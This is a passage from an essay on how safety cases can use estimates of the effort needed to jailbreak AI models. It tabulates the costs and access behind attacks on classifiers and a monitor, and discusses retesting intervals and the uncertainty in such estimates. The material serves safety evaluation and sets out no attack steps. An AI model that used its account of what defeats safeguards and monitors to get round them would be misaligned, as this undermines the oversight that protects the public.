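Anyone using an effort estimate in a safety case needs to know which attackers it covers, what tools and access they had, when the test took place, and whether the figure estimates the effort an attack takes or only sets a lower bound on it. Published figures differ on all these points.

| Figure | Attacker and tools | Access | Date | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
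| $58, Grok 4.5 | FAR.AI's toolkit, fixed attacks | Ordinary programming interface | July 2026 | Average price in fees, without labour |
| More than $14,200, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Same | Same | July 2026 | Lower bound on average fees, for these attacks only |
| $330, a leading classifier system | Automated adaptive search that took months to develop | Accounts exempt from bans | February 2026 | Price of one search's queries, without labour |
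| "Within hours", GPT-5.6 | AISI's experts and their software | Monitor's reasoning and exact policy wording | Summer 2026 | Time to success, so an upper limit for this team |

The other columns show that the $14,200 in the first column doesn't guarantee protection against an attacker with $10,000, though a reader who saw only that column might conclude that it does.

The estimate should also identify the version of the safeguards. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* covers Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model with different safeguards, so each needs its own estimate. Safeguards can also change while the model's name stays the same. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a change after launch that made the classifier flag far fewer harmless biology requests. A test of the launch version can't show whether this change made the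 model easier to jailbreak.

### Expiry dates and retesting

If attack labour gets steadily cheaper, a developer can work out how long an estimate will remain useful. The $60,000 jailbreak has a margin of 2 against a novice with $30,000. By the decay formula, that margin lasts 3.6 months if the whole cost falls tenfold a year, and 5.8 months if it falls 4.2-fold. The developer should retest before then, and leave enough time to act on a bad result. The starting margin therefore has to be at least

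*g*^(time between tests + time to respond)

where *g* is the yearly fall in cost and both times are in years. With *g* = 10, a test every six months and a month to respond, this is 3.8, so the jailbreak would have to cost at least $115,000 at the first test.

According to Blockport, OpenAI has also committed to reassessing at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase its risk. This commitment covers the reports, and OpenAI may test safeguards more often.

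An expiry date covers only gradual decline. A developer also needs to retest after sudden changes, such as the release of a much stronger open-weight model, a change to the safeguards or the publication of a new kind of attack. In 2024 AISI already treated the discovery of new ways round safeguards as a development that could give users access to new capabilities.

Clymer and colleagues go further and recommend continuous testing, perhaps through a bounty, because it is difficult to extrapolate between tests. Some of this testing would be cheap. Repeating FAR.AI's random search costs a few thousand dollars in fees per model, although expert testers are much scarcer. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company.

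### The danger of a precise number

A precise estimate can make a guess look like a measurement. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted in 1975 that anyone could reliably estimate the effort needed to find a flaw. A safety case also includes estimates of how many people will try to find one and how long they will persist. Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

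In the earlier example, if novices persist for an average of two months instead of one, the harm added by the protected model rises from about $5 million a year to $46 million, far above the $10 million threshold. The red team's result is the same in both cases. Nobody can measure the persistence of people who haven't yet tried to build a weapon, so the release decision may depend on an estimate from a survey of experts.

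Choosing cautious values for every input can greatly inflate an estimate. If a developer doubles each of five factors to be safe, the final estimate is 32 times as high. Clymer and colleagues warn that such estimates could "cry wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. A company that has seen several false alarms may also ignore a real one.

They still think that an uncertain model is generally better than none. A company that calls its risks "sufficiently minimized" has also made assumptions about who will attack and how hard they will try, and outsiders can't check those assumptions unless the company writes them down. When the inputs are explicit, a critic can replace one month with two and see that the conclusion changes. The developer in the example should therefore report a range of at least $5 million to $46 million. The threshold lies inside that range, so the evidence doesn't yet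 support a release, even though the central estimate does.
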